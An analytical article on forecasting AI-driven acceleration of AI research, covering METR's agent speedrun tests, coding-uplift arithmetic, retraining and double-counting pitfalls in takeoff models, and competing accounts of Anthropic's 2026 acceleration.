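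METR (2026) compared agents and people by cost, defining an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

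METR then started agents from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. After more than $10,000 of spending, mostly on experiments, the agents' estimated horizons were between zero and $3,000. Even the best agents therefore kept up with people for only about the first 1.2% of improvement. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains.

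These results count against the formula for extra workers. Agents soon found the improvements they could find, and spending more on them then achieved less than spending the same money on people. Doubling K would therefore have added much less than twice the research. However, METR tested agents working alone on a very small model, and developers have since released stronger agents. A researcher assisted by agents might also achieve more than either could alone.

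Analysts can also look for acceleration in finished models, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does, but this evidence is available only after the research has improved those models.

### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa argued in a July 2026 note for METR that this increase implies an uplift above 2x for individual researchers.

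The estimate uses the Cobb–Douglas form again. If coding and the rest of a researcher's job each have a weight of one half, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8x. The uplift is smaller if the added code is less useful. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, useful output has grown only 4.4x and the uplift is 2.1x. If half of that output is also unneeded, the uplift is 1.5x.

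Research effort depends on chips for experiments as well as on researchers' output. If labour has a weight of one half and researchers get no extra chips, a 2.8x increase in their output raises research effort 1.7x. If λ is 0.5, because faster researchers duplicate one another's work as much as extra researchers would, the rate of discovery rises 1.3x. On these assumptions, eight times as much code speeds up software progress by about 30%.

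Estimates of this discount differ, even for the same company. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to give its staff an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed, to double the overall pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the requirement at about 5x. If the pace of progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power, that power is 0.19 on Anthropic's figure and 0.43 on Redwood's. A real 4x uplift would then speed up progress 1.3x or 1.8x, respectively. Redwood also doubts that the 4x is real.

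OpenAI's reports suggest where the bottlenecks are. In its September data, high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the supply of compute had also grown, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

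In November, researchers were still complaining about the agents' judgement. In interviews, they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, and credited them to people. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore be starting to help with ideas as well as code.

### Narrow and broad gains

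So far, C has stood for a single level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for accelerating software, so AI could keep getting better at optimising programs while improving little at most other jobs. The researchers expect tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and much of mathematics, to benefit first.

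Recent tests suggest this gap is real. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. The gap also exists within AI research. High Learning Rate's *Research Agents Miss the Research* (2026) describes two six-day tests in which agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents completed the engineering, but the papers' authors firmly rejected the results as research.

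A model can gain ECI points by answering difficult questions better without becoming any better at choosing experiments. This weakens the calibration above, which assumes that an ECI point has a predictable effect on research.

Acceleration may also be brief if AI improves only some of the algorithms involved in training. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, an overall gain of 1.8x. Even if AI eliminated that process's compute use, the gain would be only 2x until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in running models more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

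### Feedback through revenue

The calculations so far hold computing power fixed. To include the revenue loop from the first section, Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition:

software loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on experiments and AI workers > 1

The software loop is the product calculated earlier, which is 0.56 with 3x software growth and 9% per ECI point. If one more point raises the chip budget by a percentage b, the larger budget adds 6.5 × b through training compute, leaving data aside. It adds half that amount through research if chips have a weight of one half, for a total of 9.75 × b. This total and the software loop add up to more than one when b exceeds about 4.5%, a rate at which the budget doubles over 16 points.

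That threshold looks easy to meet, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But outside investors pay for most of the spending, and they respond to expected profits as well as to current models. Nobody has a good estimate of b. The industry as a whole also can't buy more chips without affecting their price, though a single company can.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses these links for the whole economy. In its model, discoveries in one field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress assumes that software research is fully automated, but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. The model then reaches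 a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

Real growth can't be infinite, so the six-year result is better read as a sign of how strongly the loops reinforce one another than as a forecast. The simulation also starts with fully automated software research, which no company has yet achieved. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the conclusion, provided task automation advances quickly enough.

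Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The software loop, which needs no new hardware, has the lowest odds. The other two depend on factories, electricity and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

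A forecaster who adds the revenue loop must also change their compute forecast. AI revenue paid for part of the past growth in training compute, so a model that continues that trend and then adds the chips bought with AI revenue counts some chips twice.

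## Retraining, faster algorithms and cheaper running: counting each gain once

A forecaster can double-count software gains as easily as chips. The mistake often involves retraining, because a new training method helps only after a developer has trained a model with it. A better method can make the next model more capable or shorten the next training run. Retraining and algorithmic speed-up therefore draw on the same efficiency gain, and a doubling that a developer uses for one is not available for the other.

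For a single training run on chips of a given speed,

effective compute = A × number of chips × length of the run

If A doubles and the company has the same chips, it can train for as long as before with twice the effective compute, train an equally capable model in half the time, or divide the gain between the two. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's report on automated AI research, imagine a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The developer could cut the run to 20 days, which uses up a factor of 3, and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. A forecaster who cut the run to 20 days and also raised effective compute 30-fold would be counting a 30-fold gain as a 90-fold one.

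Takeoff models that leave out retraining, such as the Full Takeoff Model and METR's model, count the gain once and ignore the delay. Adding ever shorter training runs to such a model without changing its capability equation counts the gain twice.

### One extra doubling

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author, Davidson, calls a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. Davidson measures acceleration by N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles, so a lower N means faster acceleration. His median estimate of N after AI has taken over AI research is about 5, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

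That estimate ignores retraining. When Davidson includes it, each round of progress has two steps. AI researchers improve the software, and then the company uses it to train a new model. To double the overall pace, both steps must take half as long. Five software doublings make the AI researchers capable enough to halve the time for the first step. The company uses a sixth doubling to halve the training time, so that doubling adds nothing to capability. Doubling the pace therefore takes six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

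The same reasoning gives a general rule. To raise the pace by a factor of p, the company needs p^N times as much effective compute, and it must also shorten its runs by a factor of p. The total gain in efficiency it needs is

p^N × p = p^(N+1)

With p = 2 and N = 5, that is 32 × 2 = 64, or six doublings.

Retraining always adds one doubling to N, which matters most when N is small. It raises N by 10% when N is 10 and by 100% when N is 1. The effect on calendar time is somewhat smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and each later one is shorter by a constant proportion. All the doublings together then take 7.7 months when N is 5 and 9.2 months when N is 6, an increase of 19%. When N rises from 1 to 2, the total rises from 2 months to 3.4, an increase of 71%. Retraining therefore slows the most extreme scenarios substantially but hardly affects the gradual ones. In the earlier example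 from Forethought's model, where software grows 3.5% faster after each doubling, retraining raises N from 20 to 21.

The rule also shows that retraining alone can't turn acceleration into slowdown, because if N is positive, so is N + 1. The rule doesn't help when progress would have slowed anyway, because the pace then never doubles.

### Five months or sixteen

Davidson also built a simple simulation, and its results look much less favourable to a fast explosion. It starts just after a company has used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train the first AI that can take over the company's research. At that point, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, with efficiency doubling roughly every month.

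In the version without retraining, each discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the version with retraining, the company splits its compute equally between research and continuous training, and the AI's productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute. A discovery improves only later training, so the first 100 days of training, done with the old software, make up most of the total for some time. The total is only 1.6 times its starting level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days.

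With N at 3, capability becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. In reality, progress would reach some limit first. When Davidson shortened the initial run to 30 days, the time with retraining fell from 16 months to 10. The table compares these results with those the N + 1 rule would give.

| N | No retraining | N + 1 rule | Simulation, 30-day run | Simulation, 100-day run |
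|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 9.7 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 6.5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 4.3 months | Not given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 2.0 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

(The article's table for 30-day runs labels N as the returns to research, r, but the results fit only the definition used here.)

The "20% longer" and "three times as long" figures differ partly because they use different values of N. The 20% is for an N of 5 and the 16 months for an N of 3, where the rule gives about 30%. The rest of the difference comes mostly from the length of the training runs. The rule assumes that a company shortens its runs gradually as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would already have shrunk to about 10 days by the time software was improving ten times as fast. The simulation assumes that fast progress arrives while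 runs still take 100 days. The rule therefore suits gradual automation of research, while the simulation suits a world in which AI takes over research suddenly.

In the simulation, the company that retrains faces a delay and also gives up half of its research compute, while the company that doesn't retrain keeps all of it. In this model, halving research compute doubles the time an explosion takes, from 5 months to 10. If the published slowdown includes that loss, the delay accounts for only a factor of 1.6 with 100-day runs and none of the slowdown with 30-day runs.

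Davidson's description leaves some doubt about whether his comparison includes the initial loss of research compute. He says both versions start at the same pace, with software doubling in 35 days if the amount of AI labour stayed fixed. Solving the equations from an equal start gives about 4 months and 15 months, close to his 5 and 16, so the published comparison probably cancels out that initial loss. A company that had to give up half its research compute would then need about 22 months. Whether subtracting retraining compute from the threefold slowdown counts it twice therefore depends on which starting pace applies.

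The simulation also understates how much retraining slows progress because, despite the article's title, the simulated company never starts a model from scratch. As in *GATE*, compute already used for training continues to count. After 16 months, continuous training has added about 2.4×10^29 FLOP to the original 10^29, whereas the company without retraining never adds any. Davidson mentions a version by Ege Erdil in which the company must train each new model from scratch.

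### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

The N + 1 rule assumes that a run needing half as much compute takes half as long. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread training over enough chips at once. A training run is a long sequence of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. An algorithm that needs half as many steps to reach the same performance shortens the run, but one that halves the work within each step may not, because each chip then has less to compute and spends more of its time exchanging results.

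Suppose each doubling of efficiency shortens a training run by a factor of only 1.41. Halving the run would then take two doublings, so N would rise from 5 to 7 and acceleration would take 40% longer instead of 20%. If runs had a fixed minimum length, companies could not produce new generations of AI any faster after reaching it. Progress could then accelerate further only through larger jumps between generations.

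But companies choose how long their training runs last. Eth and Davidson describe run length as a compromise between finishing early and using more compute, and they expect companies to favour shorter runs when models go out of date quickly. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date. If it starts later, it has less time to train but better algorithms. With a fixed stock of chips, the best run length is 1 divided by the rate at which the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency increases. That is 158 days if efficiency grows 10x a year, and 44 days if it doubles every month.

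So a company in Davidson's simulation would be unwise to plan another 100-day run. If it waited 67 days and then trained for 33, it would finish on the same day with about 1.5 times as much effective compute, because it would use a third of the compute but algorithms 4.6 times as efficient. The best run length also falls in proportion as progress speeds up, as the N + 1 rule assumes. This makes the 30-day results more plausible than the 100-day ones, except perhaps for the first run after a sudden jump in automation.

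The rule also simplifies by assuming that research stops while the company trains, though Davidson acknowledges that in practice the two overlap. Continuing research during training shortens each round, but discoveries made after a run has begun mostly have to wait for the next one. If efficiency grows 10x a year, the latest methods at the end of a 100-day run are about 1.9 times as efficient as those it started with, or almost ten times if efficiency doubles every month. To stop this gap from widening, the company must still halve the length of its runs whenever the pace of research doubles, so the N + 1 rule remains a fair approximation. Overlap also makes research and training compete for the same chips.

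Retraining does not change the rate of progress if it delays each gain by the same amount of time. Estimates of past software progress, such as Ho's 10x a year, come from models that developers had already finished training, so a forecaster doesn't need to reduce these estimates to allow for retraining. Retraining matters to the forecast only when progress speeds up and training runs don't shorten enough to keep pace.

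### Improvements that need no new training run

Some software gains apply to existing models immediately. Developers can write better prompts, give a model better tools, or improve its scaffolding, the software that lets it work through a task in stages. They can also run it at lower numerical precision (quantisation). Davidson thinks his version without retraining suits these gains, and perhaps fine-tuning, which needs some training but much less than a new model does.

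Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual post-training innovations often improved results in particular areas by the same amount as using five times more training compute, and occasionally by as much as using 100 times more. Davidson's simulation leaves out these gains. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs take three months, but makes an exception for large post-training gains. A company could use such gains to make early progress while its next model was training, so a realistic timetable lies between the two versions.

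A modeller who adds post-training gains as a separate term has to check whether the starting rate of software progress already includes them. Ho's 10x a year does. If algorithms for the initial training run improve 3x a year, the rest of that 10x is a factor of about 3.3. A model that applies the full 10x through retraining and then adds another 3.3x for better tools and prompts counts those gains twice, and has software improving 33x a year. The modeller can avoid this by splitting the 10x into its parts or leaving out the extra term.

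### Training efficiency and runtime efficiency

Runtime efficiency is the amount of useful output a trained model gives per unit of computing power. It matters for takeoff because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Forethought's model uses a single number for training and runtime efficiency, but analysts measure them separately. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. The compute needed to run such a system fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, a doubling every 15 months.

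For language models the evidence is less direct. In Eth and Davidson's comparison, training efficiency doubles about every 8 months, while the number of tokens a customer can buy per dollar doubles every 3.6 months. The price-based figure also includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on about 6 months for both training and running efficiency, a compromise between two different measures.

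Developers can choose whether to make similar abilities cheaper to use or to add new ones. According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI mostly did the first when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly did the second when it moved to GPT-4. When accounting for this choice, analysts can mistakenly count the gain from a smaller model twice.

Suppose a company has a model with 100 billion parameters, and a discovery lets a model with 50 billion do equally well after training on the same text. Training compute halves, and the compute needed to generate each word roughly halves too. If the company uses the model as an AI researcher, it can now run about twice as many copies with the same compute.

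But the company may instead train another model with 100 billion parameters. This one is more capable than the old model and costs the same to run, so the number of copies stays the same. The company can't have both the more capable AI and twice as many copies, so a takeoff model that includes both counts one gain twice. The error is easy to make because published figures for falling costs usually measure how much cheaper it has become to run AI at last year's level of capability, while a takeoff model should use the cost of running this year's AI.

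Runtime efficiency can also rise without any discovery. Under the corrected Chinchilla law given earlier, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss if its developers trained it on 2.6 times as much text. It would need half as much compute to run but 30% more to train. An analyst who counted the runtime saving as software progress would credit research with a gain that came from extra training compute. Distillation creates a similar problem when the analyst leaves out the teacher model's compute.

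### A model with two kinds of efficiency

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and runtime efficiency as separate stocks, A_T and A_I. Capability C depends on A_T and training compute. The amount of AI work available for research, which they call effective inference compute, is

M = A_I × K

where K is the inference compute set aside for research. People, more capable AI and more effective inference compute all help to improve both kinds of efficiency.

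This adds a feedback loop to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Better training methods produce a more capable AI, which finds ways to run AI more cheaply. The company can then run more AI researchers, who improve training methods further. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

core loop + (response of A_I to A_T × response of A_T to M) > 1

Here the core loop is the earlier loop that runs through capability alone. Each response is the eventual percentage change that follows a 1% rise, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

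The earlier value for the core loop was 0.56. If 1% more training efficiency eventually brings 1% more runtime efficiency, and 1% more AI work eventually brings 0.5% more training efficiency, the new loop adds 0.5. The total is 1.06, so the two loops together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

That sum is probably too high, because the 0.56 comes from productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported. Over that period, staff gained access to better models and developers also ran far more AI agents, so the reported gains already include some of the benefit of having more AI work, which the new loop adds again. The total would also be too high if the 1% response in runtime efficiency came from smaller models of fixed capability, since the core loop already includes the capability gain from the same discovery.

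Cunningham and colleagues think the new loop is currently weak. Agents in METR's NanoGPT test soon stopped finding improvements, so making the agents cheaper to run would have achieved little. If extra AI work stops improving training methods altogether, the new loop disappears. Runtime efficiency could then keep accelerating while capability did not.

### Cheaper experiments

Better training algorithms can reduce the compute needed for both experiments and final runs. One discovery can get credit for both savings, because experiments and final runs use different chip time. Double counting would mean crediting the same chip time or the same months of work twice.

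When people count the gain from more efficient experiments twice, they usually do so in the returns to research. In the earlier worked example with 10x software growth and equal weights, experiments that need less compute seemed to raise the relevant return from 1.1, for labour alone, to the full r of 2.2.

But that r measures experiments by the raw compute they use. If algorithms were already reducing the compute each experiment needed during those years, researchers ran far more experiments than this measure captures, and the observed progress required all of them. These uncounted experiments are part of the reason r looks so high.

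To include cheaper experiments consistently, the analyst has to measure research effort the same way in the past and in the forecast. Experiment compute, measured by what it could accomplish, grew 37x a year (3.7x from more chips and 10x from better algorithms), or 3.61 in natural logarithms. Averaging that with 0.83 for staff gives research effort a growth rate of 2.22 instead of 1.07. With software growing at 2.30, r falls from 2.2 to 1.04.

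The consistent figure is therefore 1.04, far below 2.2 and close to the original 1.1 for labour alone. To be consistent, a forecaster can either leave cheaper experiments out of both the estimate and the forecast or include them in both. On a steady path with Cobb–Douglas weights, these two methods always lead to the same conclusion about whether progress accelerates. Including cheaper experiments only in the forecast doubles the apparent returns.

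Experiments that need less compute would be a new gain only if researchers started to use them differently. If companies have always enlarged their experiments in step with their frontier models, past improvements in algorithms didn't let them run more experiments. AI researchers who learned to rely on small experiments would then gain something that the historical estimate leaves out. As one reason to think this is possible, Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

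AI researchers might also get more from each experiment by finding bugs beforehand, or by stopping a run as soon as its result is clear. These gains are part of what AI labour contributes to research. A model that already gives that labour a weight should not also count them as extra experiments, unless the modeller estimated the weight without them.

### AI help already inside a trend

A trend in benchmark scores or time horizons reflects every cause of progress during the period it covers. If developers used AI to build the later models, the trend already includes some of AI's help. A forecaster who extends the trend and then multiplies it by an AI speed-up counts that help twice.

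Suppose time horizons have been doubling every 4 months, and AI assistance made progress 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Without AI help, each doubling would have taken 6 months. If AI later makes progress three times as fast as it would be without help, a doubling will take 6/3 = 2 months. The observed trend already includes the 1.5x speedup, so the correct multiplier for it is 3/1.5 = 2. Dividing the observed 4 months by three would count that speedup twice and give a doubling time of 1.3 months.

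The handling of such speed-ups can matter a lot, as in the first timelines model behind the *AI 2027* scenario. That model, the *Timelines Forecast*, released in April 2025, extended METR's trend in time horizons to predict when AI would outperform the best programmers at a leading company. It first estimated how the trend would continue without automated AI research, then sped up every version of the trend to allow for AI help. The speed-up for algorithms started at about 1.1 times and rose as AI approached the target. The model averaged this with a fixed value of 1 for computing power, which it assumed AI help would not affect.

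In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards in time and got a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which implied that AI progress had since become 66% faster. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024. A speed below 1 also makes no sense if 1 stands for research without AI, because it would imply that AI tools had slowed researchers down.

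The forecasters accepted this point in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) and traced it to a bug. Their code interpolated between the starting and final speed-ups, 1.1 and 8.5, by taking the geometric mean at the halfway point:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

They had meant to interpolate only the part that AI adds, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

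Once computing power was averaged in, overall progress at the halfway point should have been 1.4 times as fast as the trend, but the code made it twice as fast. Fixing this bug alone moved the median forecast nine months later. All the corrections together, including some that another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029.

The bug exaggerated future AI help but did not double-count it. The corrected version still double-counts slightly if the 1.1 multiplier is measured against research without AI. METR's recent data come from models whose developers already had that help, so the trend should start with a multiplier of 1. The error makes initial progress about 5% too fast and shortens a 4.5-month doubling time to 4.3 months. It would matter much more in a forecast made from 2026 data, because developers now get more help from AI.

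titotal's other complaint was that the model squeezed the timeline twice. In about 45% of the original simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last even before the AI speed-up. The forecasters justify this mainly by arguing that the skills needed for very long tasks carry over from one task to another, so each doubling should become easier. That cause is distinct from AI help, and a model can include both. But their original write-up also cited a recent shortening of the doubling time, from 7 months over 2019–2025 to 3.5 months in 2024–2025. If AI help caused some of that change, both adjustments include it. The forecasters now agree that the recent change is weak evidence, so the overlap is probably limited.

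Their next model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than their first one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to smaller speed-ups before full automation. By 2026 the forecasters were also adjusting the model so that its starting amount of AI help matched an estimate from actual present-day use (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026).

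### A checklist for double counts

1. **Spend each gain once.** For every improvement in training efficiency, write down how much goes into capability and how much into shorter runs. The two factors should multiply to the original gain.
2. **Add up the chips.** Training, experiments and AI researchers can't together use more computing power than the company has. Count teacher models and AI-written data in one category only.
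3. **Price the model actually in use.** Before adding more copies of an AI researcher, check that the saving applies to the new, more capable model and not just to last year's level of capability.
4. **Keep the same units.** If the forecast counts cheaper experiments or AI labour as research effort, the historical estimate of r must count them too.
5. **Divide out existing AI help.** Before applying an AI speed-up to a trend, divide it by the speed-up already present when the data were collected.
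6. **Run the model backwards.** It should roughly reproduce past progress, and its estimate of AI help should approach 1 for the years before AI was useful in research.

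## Dividing the credit for Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI itself had caused most of the speed-up. Karthik Tadepalli replied three weeks later that chips accounted for much of it. A forecaster judging between these claims has to separate training compute from research compute and avoid counting the same gain twice, even though much of the evidence is confidential.

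### What METR measured

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen of the company's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

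The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. The choice of when the faster trend begins can change the result considerably. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example from the company's earlier estimates. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) if it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends heavily on the jump to a single model.

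METR had more models, including some that Anthropic had not released. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

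### Why METR credits AI

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A rough calculation shows how large the change would have had to be. Suppose that training compute and software each supplied half of the earlier progress:

overall pace = ½ × pace of compute growth + ½ × pace of software progress

The paces of compute growth and software progress both start at 1 and are measured in logarithms. If the pace of software progress had not changed, compute growth would have had to triple to double the overall pace. For a company whose training compute had been growing 5x a year, that means 5³, or 125x a year. Anyone with access to the company's records would notice such an increase. If the pace of compute growth had not changed, the pace of software progress would have had to triple.

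METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot retrace how METR reached this figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made them because the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

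The 80% applies to the pace in autumn 2026. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first acceleration, in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. So the 80% mostly reflects people working faster with AI.

The figure is therefore the opinion of well-informed observers, which other researchers cannot check. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think it did not just confirm its own assumptions.

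### A late start with reasoning models

The index had sped up once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score across all developers began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in a comment on METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that this earlier acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled.

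Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. OpenAI's faster trend also lasted, so a company can apparently sustain a doubled pace without much help from AI. One-time accelerations like these would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, some of which had sped up earlier.

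METR's distinction between late 2025 and the current pace partly answers this objection. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may have sustained it as the early gains ran out. But METR's reasons for believing that AI assistance sustained the acceleration are redacted.

Pretraining loss could help to separate these causes because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December, after OpenAI had published its own. If AECI sped up in late 2025 while the decline in loss did not, that would favour nostalgebraist's explanation but not prove it, since AI assistance could also have improved reinforcement learning first.

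### Tadepalli's arithmetic

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up software progress with more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add experiment compute. When AI helps researchers write and launch more experiments, each extra chip becomes more useful because researchers have more experiments ready to run.

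Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With these exponents, the benefit of one more unit of compute depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI doubles the productivity of labour, the company has to double research compute to bring that benefit back to its old level. If the price of compute stays the same, doubling research compute is also the most profitable choice. Research compute therefore grows in proportion to AI uplift.

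The tripling of software progress from the earlier calculation shows how the credit divides. On a logarithmic scale, METR's 80% is a factor of 3^0.8, or 2.41, and other causes supply the remaining 3^0.2, or 1.25. In Tadepalli's model, the 2.41 comes from making labour 2.41 times as productive and expanding research compute by the same factor:

- AI uplift contributes 2.41^0.55 = 1.62
- extra research compute contributes 2.41^0.45 = 1.49
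- other causes contribute 1.25

The three factors multiply to 3. Their natural logarithms are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.22, which sum to 1.10, so AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, compute for 36% and other causes for 20%. The AI and compute shares are 0.55 × 80% and 0.45 × 80%, so they don't depend on the size of the acceleration.

### Changing the exponents and the cost of chips

The assumption of a constant price is doubtful because a company that wants more research compute must buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about 10x a year, so diverting chips from customers would probably cost it a lot of income.

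If compute becomes more expensive as the company uses more of it, the company adds less. Let a be the exponent on labour and 1−a the exponent on compute, and let the cost of the last unit of compute rise in proportion to (research compute)^e. The company expands compute until the benefit of the last unit equals its cost, so an uplift of K raises research compute by

K^(a/(a+e))

AI's share of the joint effect of uplift and compute is then (a+e)/(1+e). Multiplying this by 80% gives AI's share of the whole acceleration:

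| Exponent on labour | Constant cost | Cost rises 1.5x per doubling of compute | Cost doubles per doubling | Cost rises 4x per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 27% | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 55% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.55 | 44% | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 72% | 75% | 76% | 77% |

Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half therefore holds only if the cost of compute is fairly stable or labour's exponent is very low. The spending data in the section on experiment compute suggest a labour exponent of a half or less, which lowers AI's share. Rising compute costs raise that share, and they affect it more than the choice between exponents of 0.50 and 0.55 does.

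Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the reply, lists conditions under which Tadepalli thinks AI's share could reach 80%. In one, the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5x with every doubling. In another, Anthropic has made less than a third of the best adjustment a year after the acceleration began, which he finds hard to believe. With his exponents, each condition gives AI about 80% of the joint effect of uplift and compute. But if other causes keep their 20%, AI's share of the whole acceleration is about 64%, and it reaches 80% only if research compute did not respond to the uplift at all.

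Some evidence suggests that Anthropic could have expanded its research compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on its compute growth. According to Barlark, METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, and Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply add more.

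Barlark also quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This suggests that labour and compute are complements. Complementarity strengthens the incentive to add chips, and Tadepalli calculates that it would keep AI's share of the credit below 75% even if marginal cost rose 4x with each doubling.

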